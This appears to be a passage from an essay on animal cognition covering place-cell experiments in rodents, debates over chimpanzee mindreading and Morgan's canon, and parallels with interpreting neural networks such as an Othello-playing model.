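The oldest kind of intervention is to damage the hippocampus and see what the animal can no longer do. In a sunburst experiment by Carolyn Harley, rats with hippocampal damage before training spread their choices evenly among the paths, while rats damaged after training still chose the shortcut more often than chance. The shortcut was one of the two paths next to the training route, and undamaged rats tended to favour both, so the rats may not have been using a map. If they were, the hippocampus might be necessary for making a map but not for using one.

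Removing a whole structure can't show what any of its states represent. To test what place cells represent, Nick Robinson and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run along a virtual corridor and lick for a reward at a certain spot. They identified place cells by imaging the hippocampus, then used light to activate a small number of them. When they activated cells that normally fired at the rewarded spot, the mice licked more, as if they had reached it. This fits the idea that the cells represent that place and that the mice use them to decide when to lick. But the licking alone would also fit the idea that the cells represent an expected reward or help to trigger licking.

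An earlier experiment by Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues (2015) is harder to explain in those ways. They found a place cell's field while a mouse explored an arena. Then, as the mouse slept, they delivered a rewarding electrical stimulus to its brain whenever that cell fired. After waking, the mouse went to the cell's place field and spent much more time there than before. It had received no reward at that spot, so only the cell's firing during sleep linked the reward to the place. The cell must have kept its connection with the place while the mouse slept somewhere else, and the mouse must have used that connection to choose where to go.

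Both experiments show that place cells help to control behaviour in a way that matches what the cells supposedly represent. Neither required a new route, so they don't show that the mice had a map in the strong sense. A more demanding test would activate cells for several places in turn and check whether the animal sets the correct course to the same goal from each. Beckmann and colleagues did this with the taxi network at thousands of intersections.

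### How the evidence compares with that from networks

Researchers who study artificial networks can run tests that are out of reach for those who study brains.

| | Artificial network | Animal brain |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Every activation | A sample of neurons |
| Editing | Any activation, by an exact amount | Selected neurons, or a whole region |
| Repeating a test | From exactly the same state | The animal may have learned from the last test |
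| Past experience | Usually available in full | Rarely known, except for animals tracked from birth |
| Comparison without learning | A copy with random values | No exact equivalent |

Neuroscientists can record only a sample of the neurons in the hippocampus, so they can't swap one complete state for another, as researchers do with the layers of an artificial neural network. An intervention that has no effect is also harder to interpret in a brain, because thousands of unrecorded neurons may carry the same information. The mouse experiments would be very difficult to repeat in a flying bee, which is one reason the dispute about bees still depends almost entirely on behavioural evidence.

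Evidence from brains is easier to interpret in one respect. Researchers discovered place cells by recording single neurons as rats moved around, without training a decoder. Nobody could have found the taxi network's overlapping codes for intersections this way. Since a single place cell can reveal a good deal about where an animal is, there is less reason to suspect that a decoder is computing the location itself rather than extracting it from the neurons' activity.

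It may also be easier to explain how a brain state represents something than how a state of an artificial network does. Animals that lose their way are more likely to starve or be eaten, so evolution has presumably favoured brains that keep track of location. Some theories hold that what a state represents depends on its function, and on those theories this history helps to explain how a brain state can represent a place. Whether training can play the same role for a network is disputed.

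But the difference is smaller for particular places. Evolution can't have selected a neuron to track one fig tree in Tel Aviv. If activity in a bat's brain represents that tree, that is because the bat learned where the tree was, just as the taxi network acquired its code for an intersection in training. Evolution gave the bat the ability to learn places and a need for food, which makes it matter to the bat whether it gets them right. The network has no such need, and after training, a wrong turn changes nothing inside it. A theory of content that requires a state's errors to matter to the system will therefore treat the bat and the network differently, while one that requires only a history of correction could treat them alike.

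## Mindreading in apes and the preference for simpler explanations

Apes may also model what other animals see, want and believe, an ability psychologists call mindreading or theory of mind. Nobody can observe these mental states, unlike the hedges and hills that a bee might map. Psychologists have argued about whether chimpanzees can mindread since David Premack and Guy Woodruff raised the question in 1978. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, describes two interpretations of positive results. One camp accepts them as good evidence of mindreading. The other thinks apes could get the same results by predicting behaviour from other behaviour, without representing any mental states.

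### Competing for hidden food

In early experiments, chimpanzees could beg for food from one of two people. They preferred a person who faced them to one who had turned away, but they begged just as often from someone with a bucket over her head as from someone who could see them. Hare, Call and colleagues tried a more natural task in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), where "conspecifics" means members of the same species. Chimpanzees rarely get food from helpful strangers, but they often compete for it.

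A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room that contained two pieces of food. One piece lay in the open and the other on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where the dominant couldn't see it. Dominants took nearly all the food they could see. The subordinate had a slight head start, so it had to choose before it knew where the dominant would go. Subordinates chose the hidden piece far more often than the one in the open.

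A follow-up, *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001), tested whether subordinates also keep track of what a rival has seen earlier. The food was now always on the subordinate's side of one of two cloth bags, so the room looked the same in every condition. The dominant either watched the food being hidden, was uninformed because its door was shut, or was misinformed because it saw the food go behind one bag but the experimenters then moved it while the door was shut. Of the nine subordinates, eight got more food when the dominant was uninformed than when it had watched, and none got less. The same was true when the dominant was misinformed. Subordinates also went for the food more readily when a new dominant replaced the one that had watched. But when they had to choose between two hidden pieces, only one of which the dominant had seen hidden, they showed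 no consistent preference.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) found that subordinates ended up with more of the hidden food, but mainly because the dominant took the visible piece and left the hidden one. The subordinate's first reach is a better guide to what it knows. The table shows in how many of 19 pairs the subordinate favoured either piece.

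| Version of the test | Hidden piece | Visible piece | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Better barriers | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Subordinate reached through a hole in its door | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The pairs came from only seven chimpanzees and were tested in a smaller room with the food closer together, so the test may have been less sensitive than the original. A later study by Juliane Bräuer, Call and Tomasello found the preference for hidden food again. But the more important objection would apply even if every laboratory found this preference.

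### The logical problem

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that no experiment of this kind could show that chimpanzees represent seeing. Their argument has become known as the logical problem:

1. An ape that predicts what a rival will do from what the rival sees must first register observable cues, such as which way the rival is facing.
2. An ape that registers these cues could also have a rule that links them directly to what the rival does next.
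3. In these experiments, the rule predicts the same behaviour as the hypothesis that the ape represents seeing.
4. A result can favour one hypothesis over another only if they differ in how probable they make it.

So the experiments can't show that the ape represents seeing.

In the 2000 experiment, the rule might be "a dominant goes for food if nothing stands between the food and its face". For the follow-up, the rule has to include past events: "a dominant goes for food if it was present and facing the food when the food went where it is now". This rule also covers the case where one dominant replaces another, because the new one was not present then. Better controls don't exclude this kind of explanation, since each adds a cue that another rule can include.

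Povinelli and Vonk assume that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what will happen next. They also claim that this explanation is simpler than one in which chimpanzees reason about seeing. In their view, a chimpanzee that reasons about seeing would still need the behavioural categories, so the rival explanation requires two abilities when one is enough.

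They also offer a possible evolutionary explanation for why it is so tempting to think that chimpanzees read minds. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees may have been good at predicting behaviour, and humans may later have acquired the ability to redescribe the same behaviour in terms of minds. If so, chimpanzees would do many things that people can't help seeing as signs of mindreading.

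### Barriers that look alike

Povinelli and Vonk propose a test that avoids this problem, adapted from a suggestion in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998). A chimpanzee plays with a red bucket and a blue one. With the red bucket over her head she is in darkness, but she can see through the blue one. She then meets two people, one wearing a red bucket over their head and the other a blue one, and can beg from either. She has never watched anyone behave with such a bucket on, and the colours are arbitrary, so she has no rule about how people in blue buckets act. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she has presumably used her own experience to work out who can see her.

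Human infants pass tests of this sort. In one, infants who had worn an opaque blindfold were less likely to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult than infants who had worn a trick blindfold that let them see. The evidence from chimpanzees is mixed. When begging or following someone's gaze, chimpanzees didn't favour people in see-through masks or visors. But Karg et al. (2015) also let them steal food from a competitor from behind either of two screens that looked the same, and they preferred the screen they had found to be opaque.

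Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that Povinelli and Vonk's own criticism applies to the bucket test. The chimpanzee may learn that the blue bucket leaves a line of sight open, which is a fact about the bucket. It could then apply a rule it already has, that people respond to begging when there is an open line between their eyes and the beggar. Andrews would rather study whether apes look for explanations when someone behaves oddly than ask them to predict behaviour.

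### Expecting someone to make a mistake

Many psychologists regard an understanding of false beliefs as the best evidence of mindreading, because it requires a prediction based on what someone believes rather than on the facts. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the classic test for children, in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. Another doll then moves the marble to a box, and children have to say where Sally will think it is. Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand what others perceive and want, but that there was still no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

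*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) describes a test that needs no choice or reward. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched videos while a camera tracked their eyes. In one video, a man sees someone in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. The man goes away, and then Kong leaves. When the man returns and walks towards a point between the haystacks, an ape that expects him to act on his false belief should look at the haystack where he thinks Kong is. A second video used a stolen stone and two boxes.

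Each video had two versions. In one, the man saw Kong or the stone move from the first hiding place to the second, so he should search the second. In the other, he missed this move too, so he should search the first. An ape that always looked at the last hiding place would be right in only one version.

| | Apes tested | Looked at either place | Looked first where the man should search |
|---|---|---|---|
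| Haystacks | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Boxes | 30 | 22 | 17 |

The result for haystacks could easily be chance (*p* = 0.098), but the result for boxes (*p* = 0.016) and the combined result for the 29 apes that saw both videos (*p* = 0.001) are stronger. Heyes suggested that the apes might be reacting to general features of the scene that affect attention and memory. *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a version that had no living agent, and the apes did not show the same pattern. However, Krupenye and colleagues accept that the apes could have used the rule that people search for things where they last saw them.

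*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) combined this design with the idea behind the bucket test. Apes first saw a cloth barrier up close. For some it was opaque and for others it was a see-through mesh, but the two looked identical from a distance. All the apes then watched a video in which a man hides behind the barrier while Kong takes the object away. Only apes that knew the barrier as opaque should expect the man to search where the object had been. Since both groups watched the same video, a rule about the man's visible behaviour can't explain a difference between them.

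The researchers measured how long each ape looked at the box the man should search (*t*) and at the other box (*d*), and calculated

score = (*t* − *d*) / (*t* + *d*).

Apes that knew the barrier to be opaque favoured the expected box (*p* = 0.019), while those that had seen through it favoured neither. The difference between the groups was only narrowly significant (*p* = 0.033). Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box in the relevant six seconds, and first looks, the measure used in the 2016 study, didn't differ between the groups.

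Another reason for caution is that the original infant experiments have been hard to repeat in full. Kano and colleagues report that attempts have generally worked when the person sees the object move, but not when the person misses the move. They deliberately chose the second, harder version, and their apes did what the earlier apes had done. But largely the same team ran both studies, and most of the apes had taken part in the first. An independent replication with new animals would be more useful than further analysis of these 30 apes.

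Some support comes from a task in which apes act instead of looking. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) gave apes a chance to help a person who was trying to open a box. The apes' help differed depending on whether the person knew that an object had moved to another box.

Even if apes track what others have seen, they may not represent beliefs. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have proposed a simpler system that records only where each agent last encountered each object. Such a system could explain how the apes responded to the videos, but it would fail when someone is wrong about what an object is. Suppose a toy is red on one side and blue on the other, and a man who has seen each side separately thinks there are two toys. A record of where he last encountered the toy wouldn't predict his mistake.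 Kano and colleagues say that researchers still need to test apes on mistakes of this kind.

### Many rules or one state

Halina has argued that the logical problem is ordinary underdetermination, which means that more than one theory fits the evidence. Scientists always learn about things they can't observe through things they can. A physicist who argues for electrons from instrument readings could face the same objection, because a rule linking the instruments' settings to their readings would predict the same readings. The objection also applies to people, since some set of rules about behaviour would fit other people's apparent mindreading, yet few psychologists conclude that human adults don't represent what others see.

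This answer doesn't show that apes are mindreaders, but it means that sceptics need to identify a particular rule that fits the behaviour and give a reason to think that the ape had it before the experiment. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, complain that such rules cover only parts of the evidence and that there is rarely any sign that the animals had the experience needed to learn them.

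Suppose an ape that represents seeing would pass each of five new tests with probability 0.8. An ape that doesn't represent seeing would pass a test only if it happened to have the right rule for it, which has probability 0.5. If the tests are independent, the first ape passes all five with probability 0.33 and the second with probability 0.03, so passing them all favours mindreading by about ten to one. This ratio is smaller if one general rule covers all five tests.

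The psychologist Andrew Whiten described how a single internal state, called an intervening variable, could replace many rules. Suppose four cues show whether a rival can see something, and apes can respond in five ways: taking food, hiding, begging, helping or following the rival's gaze. Linking every cue directly to every response takes 4 × 5 = 20 rules. If all the cues feed one internal state that guides all the responses, 4 + 5 = 9 rules are enough.

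This weakens Povinelli and Vonk's claim that their explanation is simpler. A mindreading ape has to register which way its rival faces, but it doesn't need a separate rule for what rivals do in each case. Povinelli and Vonk accept that suitable data could favour an intervening state for seeing, but deny that the evidence on chimpanzees does.

The two arrangements also predict different behaviour when an ape discovers that a barrier is transparent. An ape with a single state should change all five responses at once, whereas an ape with separate rules would have to learn each change on its own. The existing results fit poorly with the mindreading account, since chimpanzees used their experience of see-through materials when stealing food but not when begging. They may care more about stealing, but that would need to be tested.

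Alternatively, the single state might represent an open line of sight instead of seeing. That would unify the responses equally well, so the argument from simplicity supports an intervening state but doesn't settle what it represents. Mirrors can help separate the two, because a person can see a chimpanzee in a mirror without facing it. Kano and colleagues cite an experiment in which chimpanzees gestured to people in mirrors as evidence against the line-of-sight account. A sceptic could reply that the chimpanzees have learned that lines of sight bend at mirrors. But the choice between the two names matters less as the role of a "line of sight" becomes more like that of seeing.

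### Morgan's canon

Psychologists who prefer the behavioural explanation often appeal to Morgan's canon, a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Under this rule, psychologists should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan later added that a higher explanation is acceptable if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

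People often treat the canon as a case of preferring simpler theories, but "simpler" can have several meanings. Here is how each meaning applies to the example with four cues and five responses.

| Meaning of "simpler" | Which explanation is simpler? |
|---|---|
| Fewer separate links | One state for seeing (9 against 20) |
| Fewer kinds of state | Rules about behaviour |
| A lower faculty | Rules about behaviour, if they count as lower |

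Morgan admitted that it may be simpler to suppose that animals reason as people do, but he denied that being simpler made this explanation true. So his canon needs a justification other than simplicity.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has offered an argument for preferring the simpler explanation in a limited range of cases. If a higher faculty would let an animal do everything a lower one does and more, and the animal never does more, this is evidence for the lower faculty. Like any other evidence, it counts only if someone has looked for the extra behaviour. Sober has also examined an evolutionary argument on the other side. If humans and chimpanzees do the same thing, it may take fewer evolutionary changes for both to have inherited one mechanism than for each to have evolved its own. Povinelli and Vonk reply that close relatives can differ, since some bats echolocate and others don't.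 They also hold that the mechanism humans and chimpanzees both inherited is the one for predicting behaviour.

Another defence of the canon is that people attribute minds too readily, so they should correct for this by favouring simpler explanations. Cameron Buckner replies that people also compare animals with an inflated picture of human thought, a bias the canon does not correct. For example, someone who steps back from the kerb because a driver is looking at a phone may be using a rule about drivers, not a theory of the driver's mind. Buckner recommends David Hume's principle that when people and animals do the same thing, we should try the same explanation for both.

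Simon Fitzpatrick would abandon the canon altogether. He thinks researchers should accept an explanation only if the evidence favours it, whether it involves a higher or a lower process. This seems right. If Hare's experiments can't show whether chimpanzees understand what others see or follow a rule about cues, they don't justify accepting the rule by default.

There might still be a practical case for a default if a wrong attribution were worse than a wrong denial. Sober's answer is that both are errors, and it is hard to see why one should always be worse. The costs depend on the decision. If *p* is the probability that chimpanzees can tell what others see, it makes sense to act as though they can when

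*p* × (cost of a wrong denial) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a wrong attribution).

A zoo designer who thinks a wrong denial is four times as bad as a wrong attribution should act on any probability above 0.2. A psychologist choosing a textbook example might want 0.95. How bad each mistake would be doesn't change *p*, so the embarrassment of making one kind of mistake doesn't make the canon a guide to what is true.

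Vonk (2020) reported that most researchers in the field carefully consider alternative interpretations of their results. In the same year, Povinelli wrote that his earlier optimism that experiments could reveal higher-order thinking in animals needed "considerable dampening".

### Surface statistics as the lower process

In debates about neural networks, researchers often treat surface statistics as the default explanation, as Morgan did with lower faculties. Premises like Povinelli and Vonk's apply to a network that tracks an Othello board. The network must first take in the moves, and a rule that links lists of moves to legal replies would predict the same output. Researchers who claim that the network has a model of the board are then expected to rule out every shortcut, while those who suspect a shortcut often don't say which one.

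Here too, an explanation can be simpler in one sense and more complex in another. The complete table for noughts and crosses uses no representation of the grid, but it needs far more rows than there are positions. Buckner's warning also applies, because people use shortcuts in games and still count as knowing where the pieces are. As with apes, it is sensible to start by stating the rival explanations precisely and to leave the question open until something favours one of them.

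The parallel fails because researchers have more ways to investigate a network than a chimpanzee. Tomasello and Call could only complain that nobody knew whether their chimpanzees had had the chance to learn a given rule. People who train a network can search its training data, or remove the relevant examples and train it again. They can also examine the network's internal states to see which process runs. In the Othello network, researchers found both a representation of the board and local rules that help to build it. Neither side would have reached that answer by relying on its default explanation.

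Internal states are harder to study in brains than in neural networks. In 2020, Taketsugu Hayashi and colleagues reported that macaques looked ahead to where a person with a false belief would search, and that they stopped doing so when a drug silenced part of the prefrontal cortex. This shows that the region matters, but not whether its activity represents a belief, a line of sight or something else. With the Othello network, researchers could edit the internal state to represent a board that no sequence of moves produces, then check whether the network's predicted moves were legal on that board. The equivalent for an ape would be to intervene in its brain to change what it thinks its rival has seen, keep everything it has observed the same, and see which piece of food it goes for.
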